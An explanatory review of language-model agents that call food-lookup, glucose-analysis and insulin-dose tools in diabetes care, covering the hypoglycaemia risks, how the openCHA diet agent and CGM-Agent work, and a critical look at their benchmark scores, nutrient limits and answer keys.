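# Language-model agents that coordinate health tools in diabetes care: how they work, how accurate they are and how safe

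## What does daily diabetes care involve, and what does a language model with tools add?

Diabetes is a group of chronic diseases in which the body fails to keep blood glucose (blood sugar) within a healthy range. People with diabetes do most of the treatment themselves. They measure glucose, judge meals and take tablets or insulin, often several times a day and usually for life. Software has helped with parts of this work for years. A newer kind of assistant runs that software through a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces language and that developers can prompt to choose actions. The patient types a question, and the LLM picks a program to run, such as a food database, a glucose analyser or a dose calculator, then puts the result into words. A wrong number from such an assistant can do harm within hours, mainly because of insulin.

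### Insulin and low glucose

Insulin is the hormone that lets most tissues take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, which usually leads to absolute insulin deficiency, according to a summary of the US treatment standards (NursingCenter, 2026). People with type 1 need insulin by injection or pump to stay alive. In type 2 diabetes, the far more common form, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Many people with type 2 manage it with diet and tablets, and some also need insulin.

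The difference matters to anyone building software for both groups. In the critical review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, computer scientists Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) point out that glucose changes more slowly in type 2 than in type 1 and that dangerous lows are rarer. Those lows occur mostly in people who take insulin or sulfonylureas, tablets that make the pancreas release more insulin.

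Lowering high glucose has large benefits. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), a chapter of its yearly treatment standards, cites a randomised trial in type 1 diabetes in which intensive treatment cut the rates of eye, kidney and nerve damage by 50 to 76% compared with standard treatment. But the insulin used to lower glucose can also push it too low. An injected dose cannot be removed, and it keeps working for hours even if the person skips the meal it was meant for.

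Clinicians call low glucose hypoglycaemia, and the American Diabetes Association grades it in three levels. Level 1 is a reading below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) but not below 54. Shakiness, sweating and hunger start around this point. Level 2 is a reading below 54 mg/dL, where the brain begins to run short of glucose and the person must act at once. Level 3 is any episode, at any glucose level, in which the person's mental or physical state has changed so much that someone else has to help. It can progress to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death.

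A person with low blood glucose who is awake can treat it with about 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate and check their glucose again after 15 minutes. But people with long-standing diabetes or repeated lows often lose the early warning signs, and confusion may be their first symptom. A confused patient is less able to notice that an assistant's advice is wrong or to type in the right numbers.

### What a glucose sensor records

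A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates glucose in the fluid between the cells, typically every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The readings lag blood glucose by 10 to 12 minutes on average, according to den Braber, Braem and colleagues (2024) in *Consequences of Data Loss on Clinical Decision-Making in Continuous Glucose Monitoring*. When glucose is falling fast, blood glucose is therefore already lower than the reading on the screen. The American Diabetes Association (2025) now recommends a CGM from the onset of diabetes for anyone who could benefit from one.

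Nobody can take in 4,032 numbers, so clinicians condense them. Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Time below range is the share spent under 70, with a separate figure for time under 54. An international panel, Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, set these targets for most adults:

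- more than 70% of the day in range, or 16 hours 48 minutes
- less than 4% below 70 mg/dL, or just under an hour
- less than 1% below 54 mg/dL, or under 15 minutes

For older and high-risk people, the panel relaxed the first target to 50% and tightened the second to 1%, accepting more high glucose in exchange for fewer lows. For everyone, it advised bringing lows down to target before working on the rest. Average glucose can't be used to check these targets because highs and lows cancel out. A person who spends equal time at 50 and 250 mg/dL is in danger, but their average is 150, which looks acceptable.

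A summary also depends on how much of the time the sensor was working. The panel asks for readings covering 70% of a 14-day period, because mean glucose and time in range calculated from that much data closely track their three-month values. Hypoglycaemia tracks less closely in type 1 diabetes, and the panel suggests that people with more variable glucose may need about four weeks of data to assess it.

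den Braber and colleagues checked the rule on individual patients. They took complete recordings from 84 people and deleted readings in the pattern in which real sensors lose them. With 30% of a fortnight gone, time in range shifted by no more than 2.4 percentage points in 95% of recordings, and time below range by no more than 1.0. The second figure is less comfortable than it looks, since the whole allowance for time below range is 4%. In 29 of 786 recordings the missing data alone carried the patient across that line.

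The sensors also lost 35 to 43% of readings between 10 pm and 1 am, compared with about 10% at other hours, probably because this model stored only eight hours of data and its wearers were asleep. A reassuring figure for low glucose may therefore be based on a record missing many late-evening readings, so any program that reports the figure should also report the share of readings captured.

### The mealtime dose

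A bolus is a dose of fast insulin that a person takes for a meal or to correct high glucose. The standard calculation appears in *AIDCare*, an October 2026 proof of concept for diabetes software:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The sensitivity factor is the fall in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit produces. Insulin on board is insulin from earlier doses that is still lowering glucose.

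A person who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units for a 60 g meal. If their glucose is 200 mg/dL, their target is 110 mg/dL and their sensitivity factor is 45 mg/dL per unit, they need another (200 − 110) ÷ 45 = 2 units to correct the high glucose. If 1.5 units from an earlier bolus are still active, the dose is 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units.

The subtraction at the end prevents stacking, in which a new dose adds to an earlier one that is still working. Without it, the answer here would be 8 units. *AIDCare* models the leftover insulin as decaying exponentially over three to four hours. It changes negative results to zero and caps results at a set maximum. Clinicians enter and lock the ratio and the sensitivity factor.

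The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to get accurate inputs. Three of the six numbers are personal settings, which can become outdated as a person's needs change. One comes from a sensor or meter, and another from a record of earlier doses that may be incomplete. The last is the amount of carbohydrate in the meal, which is usually an estimate.

### What software did before language models

None of this needs an LLM. *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations* describes the Bolus Wizard, a calculator built into the insulin pumps of participants in OhioT1DM, a widely used research dataset on type 1 diabetes. The wearer enters their current glucose and carbohydrate estimate. The pump combines these with the active insulin and three stored settings, then displays a dose that the wearer can accept or override. *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*,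 published in November 2026, describes a similar calculator in a phone app for patients in Iraq. The app uses fixed equations to derive the ratio and the correction factor from the patient's total daily insulin. If a patient's long-term glucose was above target, an endocrinologist first reviewed three days of readings and adjusted the doses.

In automated insulin delivery, a control algorithm adjusts the pump's dosing from CGM readings without the wearer requesting it. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis of one such system, found that over 13 weeks it cut time above 180 mg/dL compared with standard care, with no significant change in time below 70 mg/dL. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (2025) reports that in everyday use of another system, time below range was under 4% in every age group, except at the very lowest target settings.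 The American Diabetes Association no longer advises that patients meet certain treatment requirements before starting on such a pump.

An LLM that calculates insulin doses competes with devices that already do so and whose behaviour clinicians have had time to study. Neither those devices nor the apps that display CGM data can hold a conversation. Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026) note in *If Only My CGM Could Speak* that the main platforms offer only preset summaries. A patient who wants to compare weekdays with weekends has to download the data and do the calculations.

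### One question, followed through a system

When someone pastes glucose readings into a chatbot and asks about them, the LLM writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. To find time in range for two weeks this way, it has to sort 4,032 readings into three groups and keep count, and nothing guarantees that the percentage it writes matches the count. Cui and colleagues cite earlier tests in which GPT-4 often misapplied diabetes calculations and failed to recognise patterns in CGM data. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are much better at mathematics, so the problem has surely shrunk. There is still good reason to do the counting with a short program, because it gives the same answer every time and anyone can check it.

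Their own system, CGM-Agent, works this way. Suppose a patient asks for their time in range this week and last week. The LLM first checks whether glucose data can answer the question. If the patient had asked whether splitting doses would reduce their total insulin, it would reply that it has no insulin records. It then turns "this week" and "last week" into exact dates and writes two tool calls, which are structured requests for a named program to run with stated inputs, here a metric and a range of dates. The program runs on the patient's own device and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Only the summary figures go back to the LLM, which writes the reply and never receives the readings themselves.

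In a worked example from Cui and colleagues, the tool returns this week's time in range as 72% for the four days with enough sensor wear and 76% for all six recorded days. For last week, it returns 78% for the five days with enough sensor wear and 86% for all seven. The patient might hear that time in range fell by 6 points or by 10. Both statements are correct, and the LLM chooses between them when it words the answer.

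An agent is a whole system of this kind, in which an LLM chooses steps, calls tools and uses their results to finish a task. The orchestrator is the component that determines which tools or sub-agents run and in what order, and passes results between them. Its role in CGM-Agent is small, because the three stages always run in the same order unless the question is unanswerable. *Personal Care Utility* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) gives it a much larger role in a design for type 2 diabetes that runs all day on incoming data. When something happens, such as a rise in glucose after lunch, the orchestrator determines whether to send a suggestion, trigger an alert that follows a fixed protocol, or do nothing. A separate component writes the message only after the orchestrator has authorised the content.

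If the patient then asks whether 72% is good enough, the system can't calculate the answer from their readings. It needs retrieval, which means searching a chosen set of documents, such as the treatment standards, and giving the relevant passage to the LLM to answer from. In this case, the passage contains the 70% target. The main argument for retrieval is that guidelines keep changing every year after a model has been trained. Kishore and Navaneethan warn that retrieval also introduces errors. The search may return the wrong passage or an outdated guideline, or the LLM may blend contradictory passages into one confident answer.

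Combining an LLM with a dose calculator is meant to let people ask loosely worded questions, which the calculator alone cannot handle, while the calculator supplies figures and limits that the LLM cannot reliably produce. Kishore and Navaneethan say the field is moving this way for safety, because ordinary code can enforce a hard rule, such as a maximum dose, whatever the LLM writes.

The code can enforce a rule only on requests that pass through it, and an LLM may answer from memory without calling the tool. Exact arithmetic also can't correct a bad input. When Cui and colleagues tested CGM-Agent, most errors came from misreading what the user meant or which dates they had in mind, and few came from the computation.

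### Four uses, in order of risk

The stakes depend on who acts on the output. Kishore and Navaneethan sort the uses of LLMs in diabetes care into four classes by rising risk. The first is paperwork for clinicians, which covers summarising notes, drafting records and looking up guidelines. The second is decision support, where the software might flag a prescription that departs from the guidelines and a clinician decides what to do. The third is education and practical help for patients, including diet advice and medication reminders. The fourth is treatment advice that reaches the patient with no clinician in between, on insulin doses, changes to sulfonylureas or how to treat low blood sugar. They reviewed literature up to December 2025 and found no system in this fourth class with evidence of their top grade, which they gave to the prospective trial supporting an authorised eye-screening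 device.

The two authors proposed this ranking themselves, without a clinical co-author, and they state that they did not validate the classes with endocrinologists, primary care physicians or diabetes educators. The ranking's central idea is still sound. A professional has a chance to catch a mistake in the lower two classes, while the patient is the only check in the upper two.

The third class is harder to separate from the fourth. A patient can move from one to the other with a single follow-up question, by asking how much carbohydrate is in a bowl of rice and then how much insulin to take for it. Even the answer to the first question has a different use depending on the patient's treatment. It is diet education for someone who takes only metformin, a tablet that rarely causes low blood sugar, but it is the first number in the bolus formula for someone on mealtime insulin.

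## How does an orchestrator judge whether a day's meals suit someone with diabetes?

Diet advice belongs to the third of those classes, and one early diabetes agent gave only diet advice. *Knowledge-Infused LLM-Powered Conversational Health Agent* (Abbasian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that takes a description of a day's meals and labels each of seven nutrients "risky" or "not risky". The system ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, but its way of dividing the work between an LLM and ordinary code is still common. The team also published enough detail for readers to check some of its work.

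In one example, a user asks whether the day's meals are appropriate for their diabetes. They had a spinach and banana smoothie for breakfast, a quinoa salad with grilled vegetables for lunch and a beef stir-fry with brown rice for dinner.

### From question to answer

The team built the agent on openCHA, an open-source framework for connecting an LLM to outside data and programs, which Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues described in *Conversational Health Agents* (2023). The framework supplies the orchestrator, and developers add the tools their application needs. For the diabetes agent, the team developed a food lookup tool and a risk assessment tool.

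The user types a question into a web chat page, the interface, which sends it to the orchestrator. The task planner acts first. It is an LLM that chooses which tools to run and never writes to the user. Its only information about each tool is a developer's description, which gives the tool's name, purpose, inputs, outputs and any other tools it depends on. A vague description can therefore lead the planner to choose the wrong tool, even if the tool it describes works correctly.

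The planner uses Tree of Thought prompting. In the original technique, a model generates several partial solutions, scores them and continues from the most promising. openCHA uses a much shorter version that fits in one prompt. The prompt lists the tools, the conversation so far, any actions already taken and the user's question. It tells the LLM to propose three strategies, each a sequence of tools, then give the pros and cons of each and write "Decision:" followed by the steps it has chosen. Comparing plans is meant to make the LLM less likely to act on a poor first idea. For the meal question, the sensible plan is to look up the foods, then compare the day's totals with a set of limits.

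In response to a second prompt, the LLM turns its decision into a few lines of Python code. Each line names a tool and its inputs, and stores the result under a label that later lines can use. The prompt includes an instruction not to change a result's wording between tools. Passing a label is safer than having the LLM retype a list of nutrient values, because the LLM might miscopy one.

The task executor runs this code. The lookup sends the meal description to Nutritionix, a commercial food database that accepts ordinary phrases and returns matching foods with their nutrients. The user in the example gave no amounts, so the nutrient values are based on the database's standard servings rather than the amounts the user ate.

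Some results are too large for an LLM's prompt or are useful only to another tool. The executor puts these in a store called the data pipe and sends the planner a short key in their place. When the planner's code passes the key to the next tool, the executor fetches the data. In one of the framework's examples, Abbasian and colleagues keep a month of raw pulse readings out of the LLM's prompt by passing them this way to a program that calculates heart-rate variability. They then pass the program's output to a stress estimator.

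The second tool, the risk-assessment code, totals the day's nutrients, calculates the share of energy from carbohydrate, fat and protein, and compares the results with fixed limits. The planner can then request more steps or stop.

The response generator, an LLM with a different prompt, runs last. It receives the question and the tool results, with instructions to trust those results and answer only from them. These instructions are only text in a prompt, so the LLM can depart from them. In the example, the response generator listed each nutrient with its amount, verdict and recommended range. It concluded that the meals were "not entirely suitable" and suggested that the user consider adjusting them.

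### The test and its scores

Abbasian and colleagues collected 100 questions of this kind. To make an answer key, they looked up the nutrients by hand, added them up and judged each total against the limits, which gave 700 verdicts. They asked the agent and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4 had no tools, but they prompted it to estimate the nutrients and apply the guidelines.

| Nutrient | Range labelled "not risky" | Agent's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy, no tools |
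|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | under 45% of energy | 84% | 49% |
| Total fat | 20–35% of energy | 94% | 52% |
| Saturated fat | under 10% of energy | 99% | 68% |
| Protein | 15–20% of energy | 90% | 17% |
| Sodium | under 2,300 mg | 95% | 73% |
| Sugars | under 25 g | 91% | 58% |
| Fibre | 20–35 g | 92% | 46% |

The agent's accuracy averages about 92%, and GPT-4's about 52%. *Conversational health agents* (Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the framework paper, reports these averages as its main result for diabetes and describes GPT-4's accuracy as close to random.

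The agent did worse on carbohydrate, protein and fibre. A program that always chose the more common of the two labels would score at least 50% on each nutrient. The 2024 paper does not report how common each label was, so readers can't tell how far the agent's scores exceed what such a program would get. A score of 99% for saturated fat would be less impressive if nearly every day's meals were under the limit.

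Each of the 100 answers gave the user seven verdicts, one of them on carbohydrate. The agent got 55 of the 700 verdicts wrong, including 16 on carbohydrate, so between 16 and 55 answers contained at least one mistake.

A bigger problem with the answer key is that the team used the same limits to write the agent's code and to mark its answers. A high score therefore means that the agent applied those limits to roughly the right totals, but it doesn't show whether the limits make medical sense.

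Even as a test of rule-following, the comparison omits the most informative baseline, GPT-4 with the same tools. GPT-4's sample answer gives the same ranges as the agent's, so it evidently had the rules but not the database or the calculator. The agent did better with GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, which suggests that its advantage came mostly from the tools. With the Nutritionix figures and the risk-assessment code, GPT-4 might have done almost as well.

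A fixed script with no planner would also have been a useful comparison. Every question in the test needs the same two tools in the same order, so a few lines of code could call them. Tree of Thought planning may well help with more varied requests, but this test required very little planning.

### Checking the sample answer

The agent reported that the smoothie, salad and stir-fry contained 121.2 g of carbohydrate, 43.25 g of fat and 53.01 g of protein, supplying 46%, 37% and 8% of the day's energy. Those shares add up to only 91%, and the meals contain no alcohol that could account for the other 9%.

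The paper does not remark on this, but anyone can recalculate the shares from the grams. Carbohydrate and protein supply about 4 kcal per gram and fat about 9:

- carbohydrate: 121.2 × 4 = 484.8 kcal, or 44.6% of the total
- fat: 43.25 × 9 = 389.3 kcal, or 35.8%
- protein: 53.01 × 4 = 212.0 kcal, or 19.5%

The total is 1,086 kcal. Protein supplies more than twice the 8% that the agent reported and is near the top of the accepted range, but a reader given the agent's figure would conclude that they should eat more protein.

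Carbohydrate comes to 44.6%, just below the 45% cut-off, while the agent's figure of 46% is above it. The agent may not have miscalculated here. Its carbohydrate and fat percentages both imply a total of about 1,054 kcal, so it probably used the database's own calorie figures, which need not match the 4-9-4 rule. On that total, protein comes to about 20%, which is its upper limit. A difference of about 30 kcal in the total, less than the energy in half a slice of bread, changes the carbohydrate verdict from safe to risky.

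The answer key labels both carbohydrate and protein "risky", as the agent did, so the agent scored seven out of seven on this question and GPT-4 scored five. If the gram values are correct, applying the 4-9-4 rule to the key would change both labels, and the two systems would tie at five.

It is unclear which component produced the 8%. If the risk-assessment code miscalculated protein, the same error would appear in every answer and one correction would remove it. If the response generator changed a correct figure while writing, the errors would be scattered and much harder to find.

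GPT-4 scored only 17% on protein, a two-way choice, so its answers systematically differed from the answer key. The accepted range is narrow, and GPT-4 may have kept answering that protein was normal when many days fell outside it. But the same pattern would appear if the key understated protein, as the sample answer does. The team printed the key for only one question, so readers can't tell whether the key was at fault. With protein excluded, the agent still does better than GPT-4, averaging about 93% compared with about 58%.

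Abbasian and colleagues attribute some of the agent's errors to totals near a limit. In one case they calculated carbohydrate as 44% by hand and the agent calculated 45%, perhaps because of rounding or small differences in portion size. Portion sizes would differ more in real use, where one person's stir-fry can contain twice as much rice as another's, but the agent reported carbohydrate to a tenth of a gram without requesting portion sizes. GPT-4's answer to the same question began with a note that an accurate analysis required portion sizes and ingredient quantities, which earned it no credit in the scoring.

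### Where the limits came from

The agent's code limits carbohydrate to 45% of energy, a figure based on what people with diabetes eat rather than what they should eat. The team cite a clinical reference chapter, *Nutritional Recommendations for Individuals with Diabetes*, in which Gray and Threlkeld (2019) write that most people with diabetes in the United States report getting about 45% of their energy from carbohydrate, and that the ideal amount is unclear. This choice of limit may also explain why the agent did worst on carbohydrate. If many people's diets are close to 45%, small errors will put many of them on the wrong side of the limit.

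The American Diabetes Association's *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2025), the nutrition chapter of its treatment standards for 2026, states that no single way of dividing calories between carbohydrate, fat and protein is best for everyone with diabetes. It describes a randomised feeding study in which adults with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure ate a diet rich in fruit, vegetables and whole grains, with 45% of calories from carbohydrate. Their time in range rose by 5.2 percentage points. The agent would label that diet's carbohydrate "risky" because its rule requires carbohydrate to supply less than 45% of calories.

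Other authorities set different limits. The Austrian guidance in *Nutrition for diabetic patients (Update 2023)* (2023) allows 45 to 55%, a range the agent would flag in full. *Impact of High-Carbohydrate Diet on Metabolic Parameters* tabulates published definitions, in which some researchers call anything above 45% a high-carbohydrate diet and others call 45 to 65% typical or balanced. The agent's limit therefore has some support, but a patient who reads "risky" has no way of knowing that experts disagree.

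Abbasian and colleagues say they also based their protein range on the association's standards, and concede that there is no concrete evidence for any particular range. The association's nutrition chapter lists 15 to 20% as the usual amount for the general public, with no evidence that eating more or less improves health. Some studies have found that type 2 diabetes can be managed successfully at 20 to 30%.

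A 2019 review of type 1 diabetes and exercise had already misread the standards in this way. It stated that the association recommended getting 15–20% of energy from protein and 20–35% from fat, leaving 45–60% for carbohydrate. Kushner (2019), in *Letter to the Editor*, pointed out that the standards explicitly advise against a single distribution, and Scott, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to "Letter to the Editor"*, agreed that their review had been wrong.

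The limits in that review are consistent with each other. If protein supplies at most 20% of energy and fat at most 35%, carbohydrate has to supply at least 45%. The agent uses the same upper limits for protein and fat but requires carbohydrate to be under 45%. Apart from rounding and small inconsistencies in the database, no day's food can pass all three rules unless some of the energy comes from alcohol, so users who don't drink will get at least one "risky" verdict whatever they eat. The test could not reveal this problem because its answer key used the same rules.

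The agent compares total sugar, including the sugar naturally in fruit and milk, with a 25 g limit that the paper attributes to the American Heart Association. The association's limit is for added sugar only, and is about 25 g a day for women and 36 g for men. In the example, the agent flagged 33.47 g, though the user had mentioned no sweetened food and a medium banana alone contains about 14 g. The diabetes standards recommend whole fruit and less added sugar, so the warning could lead this user to avoid food that the standards recommend.

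The agent labels more than 35 g of fibre a day "risky", but the current standards set no upper limit. They set a minimum of 14 g per 1,000 kcal, so someone who eats 2,600 kcal a day needs at least 36 g, which is already over the agent's limit. The agent's sodium limit of 2,300 mg matches the standards.

The rules also take no account of treatment. The carbohydrate rule sets a maximum but no minimum, so a day with almost no carbohydrate passes. The association's nutrition chapter advises against very-low-carbohydrate diets for people who take SGLT2 inhibitors, tablets that make the kidneys remove glucose in the urine, because these diets can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. People on fixed insulin doses should keep their carbohydrate intake steady from day to day. If one of them responds to a "risky" verdict by leaving out the rice but takes the usual dose,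 their glucose may fall too low.

The test therefore supports only the claim that an LLM with a database and a calculator can apply stated numerical rules to described meals far more reliably than GPT-4 could from memory. Nobody in the study ate differently because of the agent, and the team did not measure anyone's glucose. Studies in this field often lack such outcomes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of patient-facing agents for diabetes, heart disease and related conditions. Half were purely technical evaluations. Results on behaviour or physical health were sparse and came mostly from pilots, short studies or single cases.

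### Food photos and food logs since 2025

Newer tools often start from a photograph, which saves typing but leaves more room for error. The software has to recognise each food, estimate the amount and determine its nutrient content. *NutriMLLM* (2026) tests the last step separately by giving a model the name of a single food, with no photo or portion, and checking the 65 nutrient values it returns against a US government database. A lookup tool like the one in the openCHA agent can solve this part of the problem, but it cannot correct a misjudged portion.

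Some food-logging apps don't look up nutrient values. The basic prompt in *SnappyMeal* (2025) instructs the LLM to estimate calories, carbohydrate and other nutrients from an image, text or audio, and to record the average if its estimate is a range. A meal estimated at 40 to 80 g of carbohydrate would be logged as 60 g, with no record of the uncertainty.

Published errors in automated carbohydrate estimates are mostly between about 14 and 25%. *AIDCare* cites that range for current image-based methods on benchmark datasets. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (2026) tested NutriDish, a purpose-built diabetes tool, on 150 food items from varied cuisines. NutriDish was off by 5.9 g on average, or 22.1%, and ChatGPT-5 did substantially worse on every measure. The paper also cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4o's average error was 18.1%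 with moderate detail about the meal and 13.7% with a full list of ingredients. The two tests used different foods and supplied different information, so they don't show that ChatGPT-4o is more accurate than NutriDish. But the lower error with a full ingredient list suggests that an agent should ask what is in a dish before it estimates.

These errors are large by clinical standards. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) compared four chatbots with clinicians on 124 meals and set the margin for equivalence at 5%. An error of 22% on a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate is about 13 g, or 1.3 units of insulin for someone who takes 1 unit per 10 g.

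General-purpose models can make more accurate dietary estimates from meal photos than specialised software. Mu, Sun and He (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving Foundation Model Dietary Estimates from Meal Images*, compared general-purpose models with a system trained on a large collection of meal images that included depth measurements. The full-size general models did significantly better on the researchers' own phone photos. The specialised system performed poorly on these photos because they differed from its training images. NutriDish reduces that problem by standardising how the user takes the picture and including an object of known size.

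The models have continued to improve, but better averages can hide poor individual estimates because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) tested models from the Claude 5.5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generations on photos from a feeding trial and found this pattern in their estimates of energy intake. A small average error is good enough for a researcher who wants the mean intake of a group, but a person on insulin needs each estimate to be accurate because they dose for one meal at a time.

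How precisely patients need to estimate carbohydrate depends on their treatment. The association's nutrition chapter reports a randomised crossover trial that compared carbohydrate counting with judging meals as low, medium or high in carbohydrate. Time in range was 74% with counting and 70.5% with the rough method, so the researchers could not confirm that the rough method was good enough. Users of most automated insulin pumps still have to enter a carbohydrate figure, but the pumps can work with a less accurate one. For general meal planning, the chapter describes filling half of a nine-inch plate with non-starchy vegetables, a quarter with protein and a quarter with carbohydrate, which doesn't require counting grams. In one randomised trial, both this method and carbohydrate counting helped people improve their long-term glucose.

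## How accurately can an agent answer questions about a person's own glucose readings?

A diet agent has to estimate how much rice was on the plate, but an agent answering questions about glucose can use a sensor's measurements. A question such as "What was my average glucose last week?" has one correct answer that a short program can calculate, so researchers can check an LLM's replies against computed answers. In these tests, much of the difficulty has been in working out which number the person wants.

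### GPT-4 with and without code

Healey and Kohane (2024) asked GPT-4 questions of this kind in *LLM-CGM*. They wrote 30 questions, scored the answers to 26, and assembled ten CGM records of up to 14 days. Five records came from a simulator of type 1 diabetes and five from real people, three with prediabetes and two without diabetes.

When researchers pasted the glucose readings into the prompt as text, GPT-4 did so badly that they didn't report its scores. In the one example they give, it declined to calculate a mean without computational tools and guessed 180 to 220 mg/dL instead.

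GPT-4 then wrote a Python script for each question, and the researchers' software ran the script on the data file. GPT-4 now got the mean right for all ten records and time in range right for nine. Its average score was 87% on the 11 questions about standard metrics and 67% on the 11 about when things happened or how long they lasted. It counted the episodes of low glucose correctly in only three records.

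Many of the remaining errors had little to do with arithmetic. The benchmark defines glycaemic variability as the standard deviation divided by the mean, but GPT-4 repeatedly gave only the standard deviation. It also never correctly judged whether today's glucose was better than yesterday's, partly because it was not given the date. In another version, GPT-4 could run code, look at the output and try again. That version calculated time above range and time below range correctly for every record, but it calculated time in range correctly for only one, even though time in range is 100% minus the other two.

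This was a GPT-4 model from January 2024, and current models write far better code. But much stronger models tested two years later still had trouble with dates and with the meaning of a question.

### How CGM-Agent handles a question

In CGM-Agent, described earlier, the LLM can only choose among 14 analysis functions and fill in their inputs. Cui and colleagues wrote the functions in advance, so metrics such as glycaemic variability have the same definition whichever LLM is running.

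A question passes through an input processor, an analytical agent and a response generator, each an LLM with its own instructions. The input processor receives the question and the current date, so on Wednesday 10 January 2024 it turns "last weekend" into 6 and 7 January. It turns "how's my sugar" into a request for mean glucose. It also requests wear time, the share of expected readings that the sensor captured, so later stages can check whether there is enough data.

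The analytical agent then decides whether to split the question into several function calls. Its instructions are to keep a comparison whole, because one function can calculate the difference, and to split a question about separate periods. It therefore splits the earlier example, "What's my time in range over this week and last week?", into two calls.

The functions select the readings for the right dates, calculate time in range for each day and average the days. They report one average for days with at least 70% of readings and another for all days with any readings. The response generator receives the original question, the rewritten one and these averages. It is told to begin with the answer, name the period and cite the figures. It may add context, such as the 70% target for time in range.

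Averaging by day gives a day with two hours of readings as much weight as a complete one, so the two averages can differ a lot. In the worked example, last week's time in range was 78% over five well-recorded days and 86% over all seven. Those figures can't both be right, because the other two days would have to average 106% (7 × 86 − 5 × 78 = 212, or 106 per day). Cui and colleagues presumably made the numbers up to show the format, and the slip doesn't affect their results. But it shows that an impossible summary can look plausible without the daily figures, which the response generator is never given.

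The process is slow. The analytical agent alone made about eight LLM calls per question, and the median wait was 75 seconds with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 98 seconds with Gemini 3.0 Pro. That wait may be tolerable for someone reviewing a month of readings, but not for someone who feels shaky and wants to know how their glucose is changing.

### Thirty questions become 1,710

Cui and colleagues tested the system on CGM records from 19 people in two public datasets. Eleven had type 1 diabetes, with 45 to 49 days of nearly complete readings. Eight had type 2, with 24 to 179 days of readings and some very large gaps. One person's record was missing 86% of its readings.

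The team generated 4,180 questions. Of these, 2,470 came from templates that spell out the metric and the dates, such as "What was my TIR on [date]?", where TIR is time in range. The other 1,710 came from 30 seed questions that three CGM users supplied in interviews. The team reused each seed with different people's records, dates and thresholds.

The 1,710 are much less varied than their number suggests. They fall into three groups:

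- 798 that glucose readings can answer directly
- 399 about something the sensor doesn't record, such as exercise, which the team replaced with a question about a time window
- 513 that glucose readings can't answer

All three counts are multiples of 57, which is three versions for each of the 19 people. If the team used every seed question equally often, the groups contain 14, 7 and 9 of them. The interviewees were also told to ask about past data and to avoid questions like "Is my blood glucose high or low right now?", so the benchmark leaves out the most urgent questions.

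A program computed the answer key using the same functions that the agent calls. As with the diet agent, a faulty function would put the same wrong answer in both the key and the agent's response, and the response would count as correct. The risk is smaller here because time in range and mean glucose have standard definitions and nobody has to choose a contested limit.

### How the models scored

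Cui and colleagues scored the analytical agent in two ways. Value accuracy is the share of numerical results within 1% of the key. F1 measures whether the agent made the right function calls. It combines precision, the share of the agent's calls that match the key, with recall, the share of the key's calls that the agent made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | F1, template questions | Value accuracy, template questions | F1, real questions | Value accuracy, real questions |
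|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 81% | 0.70 | 82% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.80 | 94% | 0.62 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.80 | 94% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.81 | 94% | 0.61 | 86% |
| Llama-4-17B | 0.73 | 75% | 0.53 | 44% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.52 | 67% | not reported | not reported |

The 1,197 real questions considered here can be answered from glucose readings, either directly or through a time window. On these questions, F1 fell to between 0.61 and 0.70 for the four leading models, but value accuracy stayed above 80%. This high value accuracy seems odd given how many of the calls were wrong.

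The scores can differ because they count different things. Suppose someone asks how their glucose was yesterday, and the answer key contains time in range, mean glucose and wear time. The agent returns time in range, wear time and a list of sharp drops. Each list has three metrics and two appear in both, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Both shared values are correct, so value accuracy is 100%. The marking instructions list missing and extra metrics separately from the comparison of values, which suggests that value accuracy covers only the metrics that appear in both lists.

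If value accuracy counts only the figures a model returned, 88% overstates how much of the key Gemini 3.0 Pro got right. Its recall on the real questions was 0.62, so it returned about 62% of the figures in the key and got 88% of those right, or roughly 55% of the key. GPT-5.2 returned 76% and got 82% of those right, or about 62% of the key. GPT-5.2 may therefore have delivered the most correct figures of the four leading models, even though its value accuracy is the lowest.

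On the other hand, the key is too strict in places. It accepts only one interpretation of each question, but a list of sharp drops is also a reasonable answer to "How was my glucose yesterday?" If the key defines "this afternoon" as noon to 5 pm and the agent uses 1 pm to 6 pm, the agent loses marks for a number that is correct for the period it chose. This is a good reason for the reply to state the period, as CGM-Agent's instructions require, so that the user can spot a mismatch.

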